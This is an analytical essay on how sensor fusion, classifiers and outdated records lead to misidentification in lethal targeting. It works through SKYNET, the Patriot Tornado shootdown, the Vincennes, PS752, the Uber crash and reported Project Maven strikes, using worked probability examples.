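The best-known attempt to pick out suspects by behaviour is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme described in slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. It searched mobile phone records in Pakistan for couriers who carried messages for terrorists. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that the NSA had records on 55 million phone users and calculated 80 variables for each. One slide gives a false alarm rate of 0.18% if the program is allowed to miss half of the couriers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 99,000 of the 55 million people.

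Citing an Ars Technica article, Best Practice AI's *The US National Security Agency achieves false positive rate of 0.008%* reports a much lower rate for a random forest that also misses half of the couriers. The two rates probably belong to different versions of the program. A rate of 0.008% would mean 4,400 false positives among the 55 million.

Neither figure is enough to calculate how many alerts were right, because nobody outside the program knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000 and the program found 500 of them, about 99.5% of the people on its list would not be couriers at the higher false alarm rate, and about 90% would not be at the lower one.

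The test behind the slides was also small. According to Popular Science, the NSA gave the algorithm six of seven known terrorist patterns, then had it look for the seventh among the normal ones. If the claim about missing half rests on those seven, the algorithm found three or four of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for three out of seven runs from about 10% to 82%, so the true share is very uncertain. The seven may also have been unusually easy to find, since the NSA already knew about them.

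The more serious dispute is about what happened to the people on the list. Ars Technica suggested that many of those killed in American strikes may have been innocent. It quoted a former director of the CIA and the NSA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata" (records of calls and locations). Popular Science points out that the slides may date from 2011 or 2012 and that nobody outside the agency knows whether it refined, dropped or used the program.

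The caution is justified because the program's value depends on how it is used. It could be quite good for deciding whose phone records an analyst should read next. With the lower false alarm rate, a flag would multiply the odds that someone was a courier by about 6,000. Even so, under the assumption above, at least nine in ten flagged people would not be couriers. The slides therefore support the claim that the program would have been a terrible basis for killing people, but they do not establish that anyone used it that way.

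Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, is an example of a false positive. Spyscape's *SKYNET* says that his calls and travel made him look like a member of al-Qaeda. He was known for interviewing Osama bin Laden and the Taliban, so he had good reason to call and travel like one of their associates. Spyscape also says that the SKYNET program put him on a "kill list", but this is unverified.

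### Rules written by hand

Classifiers that learn from data are fairly new in this field. Wood and colleagues trace military decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when developers built complex decision trees from expert knowledge. Hand-written rules avoid the problems with training labels, but they can still omit a class or define one too broadly.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, and it identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were "very broad" because they covered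 the many such missiles available worldwide. The jet met them as it began its descent, although it was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. The British board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The computer also used the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, an automatic radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using, and the board thought this made the accident more likely.

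A missing transponder reply is good evidence of a missile, but the much larger number of friendly aircraft can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missiles never reply and that one friendly aircraft in 50 has a faulty transponder. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If there are 1,000 friendly flights for every such missile, a silent object is still 20 times as likely to be friendly. Classifying it as a missile therefore requires strong evidence from its flight profile, and a profile that fits a jet on a normal approach provides very little.

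The crew saw none of this uncertainty. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

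The American account puts more emphasis on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports U.S. Central Command's conclusion that the jet's failed transponder led the Patriot to misidentify it, and that the Patriot crew followed existing procedures when they fired. The British board did not dispute that the crew followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes. The British finding is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail and a classification rule has to allow for that. An Australian Army article, The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

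A Patriot also killed Nathan White, an American pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). In the Tornado case, investigators could read the criteria and see that they were too broad. A neural network has millions of weights instead of readable criteria, so investigators would have to test it on more images to work out what went wrong.

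## How can combining sensors make a wrong identification look certain?

The Patriot's computer had two clues about the Tornado, its flight profile and the missing transponder reply, and both pointed to a missile. Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what an object is and where it is. It usually improves the estimate, because when sensors have different weaknesses, readings from one can be used to correct errors in another.

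A radar measures distance well, even through cloud, but direction less precisely, and a camera does the reverse. Together they can locate a car better than either could alone. Suppose two sensors each estimate how far along a road a car is, and each estimate has a variance (the average squared error) of 4 square metres, so it is typically off by about 2 m. If the errors are independent, the best combination is the average of the two estimates. Its variance *C* depends on the separate variances *A* and *B*:

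$$\frac{1}{C} = \frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{B} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4}$$

*C* is therefore 2, and the typical error falls to 1.4 m.

Classification can improve in the same way. Suppose a program that reads camera images mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank, and so does a program that reads radar returns. If their mistakes are independent, both programs will misidentify the same tractor only one time in a hundred. But if both make mistakes on the same tractors, such as those with a long metal boom, one tractor in ten will still be classified as a tank even when the programs are required to agree, and two sensors will appear to confirm it.

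### One report counted three times

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a house is an enemy headquarters, which is odds of 1 to 99. Three reports then arrive, each ten times as likely if the house is a headquarters as if it is a home. If the reports are independent, the odds become:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx \frac{10}{1}$$

That is a probability of about 91%. If all three reports repeat what one informant said, they count as one report. The odds are then 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, so about ten out of eleven such houses are homes.

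Copies of this kind are easy to make and hard to notice. An informant might tell an allied unit about the house, and the unit might radio it to headquarters, where a clerk enters it in a database. Another agency might intercept the radio call and file its own report. A language model might summarise the database entry and the system might store the summary as a new document. The database entry, the intercept report and the summary would have different dates, formats and authors, and none would necessarily name the informant.

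Command posts can also pass the same position estimate back and forth. One post sends its estimate to another, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If the first post treats this as new information, the variance it reports falls although nobody has measured anything. If each exchange halved the variance, five exchanges would reduce it from 4 m² to 0.125 m², and the reported typical error would be 35 cm when the real one was still 2 m.

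Covariance intersection is a cautious way of combining estimates when nobody knows how far they overlap. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

$$\frac{1}{C} = \frac{w}{A} + \frac{1-w}{B}$$

The software chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, that makes *C* smallest. For two copies of one estimate with a variance of 4, the ordinary formula gives a variance of 2. Covariance intersection gives 4 whatever the weight, which is correct because the second copy adds no information.

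Covariance intersection still improves the estimate when the sensors are precise in different directions. Suppose a radar's estimate has a variance of 1 along the line of sight and 100 across it, and a camera's has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 2 in both directions. The ordinary formula gives about 1, but that figure is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent.

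In the house example, giving each of the three reports a weight of one third likewise lowers their combined likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 10, and the probability that the house is a headquarters to 9%. If the reports were in fact independent, this is far too cautious, and staff might ignore a real headquarters. Recording where each report came from would be better, though agencies often conceal their sources from one another. Neither method helps if the informant was wrong.

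### Matching readings to objects

Before software can combine two readings, it has to match them to the same object, a step called data association. A tracking program predicts where a car should be at the next reading and draws a region, called a gate, around that point. It considers only readings inside the gate, and the simplest programs pick the one closest to the prediction.

The gate, the area in which the tracker will accept a detection as the same car, has to grow while the car is out of sight. If a car disappears under trees for 60 seconds and can move at up to 10 m/s in any direction, the gate must cover everything within 600 m, an area of about 1.1 square kilometres. In a district with 20 similar cars per square kilometre, about 23 of them would be inside it. After a gap of only 10 seconds, the gate would contain less than one such car on average.

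If the program picks one of the 23 candidates more or less at random, it has about a 4% chance of choosing the right one. If analysts had been 90% sure that the original car carried a bomb, the probability that the car now on the screen carries it is under 4%. But the track still has the same number, and everything the analysts learned before the gap is still attached to it. Knowing the roads and the car's direction would shorten the list. Some trackers also keep several possible matches until later readings favour one, which is safer as long as the operator can see that the match is still uncertain.

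People can make wrong matches too, as the analysts in Kabul did when they linked the threat reports to Ahmadi's Corolla.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

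Unlike the Tornado, the Airbus had a working transponder. It answered throughout with code 6760 in Mode III, a mode that civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can also use. About three minutes after take-off, a sailor's console briefly showed code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code.

The sailor's console accepted replies only from a set distance, called the range gate, which did not follow an aircraft automatically. He had selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, a civilian and military airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The plane flew towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield. The investigators concluded that he had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

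A signal is weaker evidence of an object's identity when it may have come from a different object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an F-14 shows the military code 90% of the time. An airliner never sends that code, but a stray reply containing it is wrongly attached to 5% of airliners. The code is then 18 times as likely to appear with an F-14 as with an airliner (0.90/0.05). Without the risk of wrong attachment, the code would be almost conclusive evidence of an F-14.

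The ship's central computer did not make this mistake and recorded only the civilian code for the Airbus. The investigators thought Captain William Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the computer's data. Instead he relied on what his crew told him, and one momentary signal soon sounded like several confirmations. The sailor announced it on an internal voice circuit, many others heard about an F-14, and somebody labelled the aircraft "F-14" on a large display. The officer advising Rogers on air defence took two sailors' reports as confirmation, although that one signal had convinced them both.

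The crew's recent experience probably made them less likely to question the label. In the month before, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. These figures are a poor measure of how common airliners were, because a crew that had recognised one had no reason to challenge it.

### The number 4474

There may have been a second wrong match. The Vincennes first reported the Airbus to other ships as track 4474, but the track number later changed to 4131. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, explains that the frigate USS Sides was using 4131 and that the computer had matched the two tracks. The computer then gave 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman.

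According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 as the Airbus approached and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the American jet, which was descending to its carrier, but the Airbus was climbing at about 380 knots.

The official investigation contradicts part of this explanation. It found that the data link never used 4131 for two aircraft at once, and concluded that no "track crossover" occurred. That finding covers only the link, so someone on the ship could still have asked about an old number. The published version does not record Rogers's question, but it has many deletions. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper written more than five years later, treats swapped numbers as one possible explanation among others.

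The crew's memories of the speed give some support to the idea that the track number was swapped. One sailor remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 knots and another at 450. The tapes show the Airbus at about 380 knots, and track 4474 at 448 knots and 110 nautical miles away when an operator briefly selected it. But both sailors also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the investigators traced another crew member's memory of that figure to the Airbus falling after the missiles had hit it. They thought that one sailor, under great stress, might have misread his console or confused range with altitude. A swapped number is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish whether it happened.

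Three other people on the ship believed that the plane was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. He doubted that the report of a descent was decisive, since the aircraft was close, came from an airfield used by fighters and did not answer warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last such report "may have been pivotal".

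Crist's view is more convincing, because the investigators themselves called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless. On the Sides, Commander David Carlson saw the plane climbing, detected no fighter radar and judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because the plane was not flying at his ship. Cox writes that Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

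### A radar turned by 107 degrees

Software can match every reading to the right object and still put that object in the wrong place. To combine sensors, it places their readings on a common map, so it needs to know where each sensor is and which way it points. If a drone's camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, an object 6,000 m away appears about 105 m from its true position. A radar track of an armed lorry could then appear over a bus in the camera's picture.

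Taking more readings does not correct this 105 m error. If each reading also has a random error of 20 m, averaging 100 of them reduces the random error to 2 m but leaves the 105 m unchanged. A program that accounts only for random error would report the position as accurate to within 2 m.

Iran said its forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020 because of a much larger error of this kind. The airliner had taken off about five minutes earlier, and all 176 people on board died. Iran's civil aviation authority found that the crew of a Tor-M1, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar, had failed to realign the system with north after moving it (Janes, 2020). According to the Iranian report, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the resulting 107-degree error "initiated a hazard chain".

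The plane's true course was 309 degrees, roughly north-west, according to World of Aviation. Adding 107 degrees gives 416, or 56 degrees on a compass, which is roughly north-east. A plane that had just left Tehran's main airport would have seemed to be coming from the south-west. According to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), the crew mistook the plane for a hostile aircraft or missile heading towards the city.

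The error came from one misaligned radar rather than from two sensors in disagreement, but a second source could have revealed it. The authorities had cleared the airliner for take-off, so somebody in the air-defence network knew about it. The launcher's screen would have shown an unknown object approaching and no airliner where one should have been. AIN reports that the operator fired the first missile without the required confirmation from his coordination unit.

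A Canadian forensic team had serious doubts about Iran's account. In its report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team criticised Iran for focusing on the operator and argued that his immediate superiors should have noticed such a large misalignment. Other flights that left the airport that morning would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction.

The team also questioned Iran's account of how the misalignment arose. Iran said the launcher had moved 100 m at 4:54 a.m. and then stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner's departure. *Command and Control Failures*, a part of the same report, calls this claim "unsubstantiated and questionable". Missile experts told the team that the error would have been harder to notice if standby meant switching off the radar, but Iran did not say whether it did.

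The sources also differ slightly on the size of the error. The Canadian report gives 105 degrees, and Janes notes that the Iranian report has 52 degrees in its text but 56 on its map. These differences are too small to change the general direction. The larger problem is that all the figures come from Iran, which fired the missiles. Misalignment fits the reported courses, but it remains Iran's explanation, not an established cause.

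### A pedestrian who kept becoming something else

Fusion can also fail over time if the system discards its earlier data about an object. The clearest published record of this comes from a civilian accident on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, published the car's log in its report on the crash.

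The car combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Its system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the past positions. It also predicted that objects classed as "other" would stay where they were.

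| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along that lane or stays still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
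| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

According to the log, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Its radar estimated her speed, but 0.4 seconds later its lidar detected her as a new, unknown object, and the system treated her as having no history and no measurable speed.

She was crossing the whole time. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 5.3 m in 3.8 seconds, more than the width of one of the lanes. Keeping her past positions would have given the system good evidence that she was moving sideways. That might not have been enough to predict that she would cross, because the system also assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could have predicted this if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

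An earlier prediction would probably have left room to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and needed roughly 42 m to stop within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. At that speed it covered 42 m in 2.1 seconds, but the system identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

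A surveillance program with the same design would treat a vehicle as new whenever its label changed from "lorry" to "missile launcher". The operator would see a launcher but would not learn that the same vehicle had been delivering vegetables half an hour earlier. The label might also keep changing. If six of the last ten readings were "lorry" and four were "launcher", a screen that shows only the latest reading would display "launcher" 40% of the time, with no sign that the readings disagreed.

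After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's class changes. That history has to include the evidence as well as the first label. On the Vincennes, the "F-14" label persisted even though the military code had appeared only briefly on a sailor's console and never in the ship's central data.

### When the sensors disagree

A common way of combining sensors can make a system more certain when the sensors disagree, although disagreement should make it less certain. Suppose a camera's classifier gives an object a 99% score for "bus" and 1% for "launcher", and rules out "crane". A radar's classifier gives 99% for "crane" and 1% for "launcher", and rules out "bus". If the three classes were equally common beforehand, a simple fusion rule multiplies the two scores for each class and rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Bus" and "crane" each end up at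 zero because one sensor ruled them out, so "launcher" gets 100%, even though both classifiers gave it only 1%.

| Class | Camera | Radar | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 99% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Crane | 0% | 99% | 0 | 0% |
| Launcher | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | 100% |

Both classifiers gave a launcher a very low probability, but the combined result gives it a probability of 1. The products add up to only 0.0001 before rescaling, a strong sign of a problem that rescaling hides. One sensor may be faulty, the sensors may have detected different objects, or the right class may not be on the list.

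Part of the problem is that each classifier gave one class a probability of zero. If each had given that class 0.1% and the class it rated most likely 98.9%, the combined result would be 48% for "bus", 48% for "crane" and 5% for "launcher". This is much more sensible, but the operator still needs to know that the sensors disagree and that the percentages do not describe one object that looks half like a bus.

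A similar problem arises when a sensor gets worse and the software doesn't adjust for it. Suppose a camera normally locates a vehicle with a variance of 4 m² and a radar with a variance of 25 m². The fusion rule weights each sensor by the inverse of its variance, so the camera gets 86% of the weight. Fog then raises the camera's true variance to 100 m², and its estimate is off by 10 m. If the software still uses a variance of 4 m², the camera's error shifts the fused position by 8.6 m, while the software reports a typical error of less than 2 m. With the correct variance, the camera would get only 20% of the weight, and its error would shift the position by 2 m.

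Developers can train fusion networks on data in which they have blurred, delayed or removed one sensor's readings. The network then learns to rely on the other sensors when something similar happens in use. Distribution shift is still a problem, because the training may not help with kinds of damage that the developers didn't simulate, such as mud on a camera lens that can leave most of the picture sharp.

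### Old records and new pictures

Fusion often combines a new reading with a record from years earlier. Suppose a database lists a building as a military headquarters, and the entry had a 95% chance of being correct when an analyst made it. If one in ten such buildings changes use each year, the chance that it is still a headquarters after eight years is 0.95 × 0.9⁸, or about 41%.

A new satellite image may show a building of the right size at the right coordinates. This confirms that the building still exists, but it would look much the same if it had become a clinic. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the probability is still 41%. But the entry now has a current photograph, and if the system also updates the entry's date, the whole file appears current. An outdated record is also at issue in the strike at Minab, in southern Iran.

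On the Vincennes, a small difference between the airline schedule and the actual departure time made an airliner harder to identify. When the Airbus appeared, a sailor checked the schedule but did not find a matching flight. Flight 655 was listed but had taken off 27 minutes late. Cox adds that the control room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The failure to match the aircraft to a scheduled flight was weak evidence that it was a fighter. If, say, 70% of airliners leave close enough to their scheduled time for a hurried reader to match them, the other 30% look unscheduled. Even if every fighter looks unscheduled, failing to find a match multiplies the odds of a fighter by only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

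### What the screen leaves out

A fused picture usually shows one symbol in one place with one name. The calculation behind it may have produced a probability, several candidate objects or an error of 100 m, but the display usually leaves these out because they take up space and an officer in a hurry wants to know what the object is.

The large displays on the Vincennes showed position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. To see whether the plane was climbing, an officer had to look at a small readout on a console. The air-defence adviser relied on the spoken reports. General Crist wrote that the adviser had a readout directly in front of him, and that a quick glance would have shown the altitude increasing.

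Operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters to a track on the large displays. The plane's label was "F-14", although "F-14? ONE MODE II REPLY" would have fitted. One officer stood up and called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The published investigation does not indicate that anyone changed the label.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, recommended that the Navy look into two changes. Showing altitude on the large displays would have let everyone who was hearing that the plane was descending see that it was climbing. Making the range gate follow the selected aircraft automatically would have addressed the cause of the stray military code.

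## What is known about strikes in which AI took part in the targeting?

Investigators had the data tapes from the Vincennes and the classification criteria of the Patriot, and they published much of what they found. No armed force is known to have published a similar investigation of a strike that used modern AI. The public evidence on such strikes covers only a few cases and comes mostly from journalists, who relied on unnamed officials, documents obtained through a lawsuit and one book.

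### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The known American cases all involve Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for searching drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept, reports that Google was the programme's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role in AI targeting, and that Palantir replaced it.

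People use the name Maven for two things. One is a set of computer-vision algorithms that several contractors trained on drone and satellite images to detect people and objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system, which combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds on one screen. The algorithms typically err by misidentifying what is in an image, such as marking a tractor as a tank. The Smart System can also display a record that was correct years ago but is now wrong, even when no detector has failed.

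Manson reports that the military introduced the algorithms in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in December 2017. The number of strikes they have contributed to since then is classified.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that an officer used it to assign a missile. With Maven involved in nearly every strike, saying that a strike "used AI" is no longer very informative without specifying which step the software performed.

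The role of Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside the Smart System, is unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and says the Smart System as a whole suggested the targets.

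### A van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS, was hiding. Barakat Ahmad Barakat was in a van a few hundred metres away. He told NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and that the friends were driving him home. American aircraft attacked the van, killing the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right hand.

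Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book on the project. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound, that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack.

As far as anyone has reported, the software only found a vehicle, and the vehicle was real. People then judged its occupants to be hostile. NPR sued the Pentagon for its credibility assessment of the strike and obtained a redacted copy, which shows what they based that judgement on.

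According to the assessment, at 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just engaged combatants. It turned onto the road to the compound, with ground troops about 344 m ahead, and drove 165 m before anyone tried to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, about 15 m in front of the van. The van kept moving, and the aircraft hit it.

The Pentagon's case that the men were a threat depends heavily on their failure to stop. NPR calculated that a van going at 15 miles per hour would have covered the distance to the shots in two or three seconds. At 30 miles per hour, it would have taken little more than one second. In that time the driver had to notice gunfire on an unlit road, understand it as an order and brake. If, to use invented numbers, 95 in 100 militants and 90 in 100 farm workers would have failed to stop in time, the likelihood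 ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. Driving on would then be almost no evidence of hostility. American forces had earlier fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says the three men saw no such warning.

The pilot thought he saw secondary explosions from the van, which would have meant it was carrying weapons. Reviewers later could not say what the explosion was. American forces drew the same mistaken conclusion from blasts at the cotton gin and in Kabul. In 2019 an official said that, according to initial reports, shots had come from the van and been aimed at the helicopters. But in an email the following year, another official wrote that there had been no shooting from the van.

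The military has never accepted that the men were civilians. General McKenzie, who also headed Central Command during the Kabul strike, said the van "displayed hostile intent". Central Command judged the allegations not credible and ordered no formal investigation. An analyst who worked on the assessment recommended adding a top-secret annex on why the men counted as belligerents, "if the existing intelligence so supports". In March 2023 Central Command told NPR it had found no record of such an annex. The Pentagon later opened a second review but, Shabibi writes, never released the results.

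Barakat's account has some independent support. The Zomia Center, which represents civilian victims, has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. The Pentagon doubted the survivor's story but apparently never contacted him. On this evidence, the three men were probably civilians. Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told NPR he would call the strike a misidentification.

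The evidence for Maven's part is weaker and comes from one book. NPR's account of the assessment, written three years before the book, describes troops seeing the van and does not mention Maven. American forces had also just fired on other people at the same junction, so the vehicle Maven detected could conceivably have been a different one.

If the vehicle was Barakat's van, the software worked as intended and still contributed to the deaths. Without it, American troops might have fired anyway, because the van was driving towards them and, at 15 miles per hour, would have reached them in under a minute. But they might also have had a better view of who was inside. Better detection gives commanders more people to classify as civilians or combatants, and in Barisha it did not help them do so correctly.

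### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven arrived in Somalia at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

Airwars compared the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, except for the deaths per strike and the last column, which are calculated from the other figures.

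| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to the US | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |

Deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because the number of strikes grew by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike grew by a factor of only 1.3. If Maven increased the harm, it did so mainly by helping the military strike more often. One of the project's aims was to find more targets faster.

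The change per strike could easily be due to chance. If the last row represents 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in five even if the underlying risk had not changed. Two or three unusually deadly strikes could account for the higher death rate, which amounts to about 19 extra deaths.

The harder problem is that the rules for strikes had also changed nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia areas of "active hostilities". During most of Barack Obama's presidency, the military could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if it judged them a threat to the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, Trump's directive allowed U.S. Africa Command to kill anyone it deemed a member. Bot Mutiny's summary says that strikes had previously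 required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, and that the Trump administration moved approval lower in the chain of command. The military also made more use of private contractors.

Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more dead civilians without software. The command's own, lower counts suggest that the rise began before Maven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) gives 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. It also quotes a critic, presenting Amnesty International's findings, who said that the United States had tripled its strikes since 2016. If the 47 strikes in 2018 were three times the 2016 figure, there were about 16 in 2016, and the number more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was in Somalia for only the last month of the year.

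A fairer comparison would use three periods: the one under the old rules, the nine months under the new rules without Maven, and the one with both the new rules and Maven. If deaths per strike had already risen in the middle period, the rules would be the more likely cause. But nine months might include too few strikes to show a rise clearly, and it would also help to know which of the 153 later strikes used Maven.

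Airwars compiles its archive from official statements, news reports, social media posts and leaked or released documents (The Intercept, 2020), so its counts depend partly on how much attention the strikes received. The military accepted almost none of the claims of civilian deaths. Africa Command argued in 2019 that al-Shabaab benefited from such claims, used old or doctored footage and coerced residents into making false allegations.

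Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support this. He does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. In reply to his questions, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. If better technology had protected civilians in Somalia, one would expect fewer deaths per strike after 2017, unless the looser rules outweighed the benefit, which the figures cannot rule out.

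### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in the south of the country. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials familiar with it have described its findings to Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. Most of what follows comes from other publications' summaries of those two outlets' reporting.

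The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the compound |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings |
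| 2019 | An American intelligence analyst notices the changes and records them |
| Later years | Staff review the building again, but nobody updates the main database |
| February 2026 | Talks with Iran collapse, and staff have days to assess more than 1,000 targets |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

The analyst entered the observations in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB, the database the military uses to develop targets, so the main record continued to list the site as military. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. According to The Decoder, its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

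Outdated images reportedly also contributed. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial satellites had photographed the walls by 2017 and the football pitch in 2018. If these dates are right, the age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because a reasonably sharp image from 2019 would have shown a school. Either the military's image was too poor to show this, or people looked at it expecting a barracks. The analysts who thought the cotton gin was an explosives factory had also started from a description of the site.

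The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders were among those who reviewed the proposed target, and that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. They were all apparently working from the same record, so their agreement added little evidence that the classification was correct. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut back, reviewed the site.

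Staff also had an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking whether the intelligence behind a target was accurate. It is unclear whether anyone started it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

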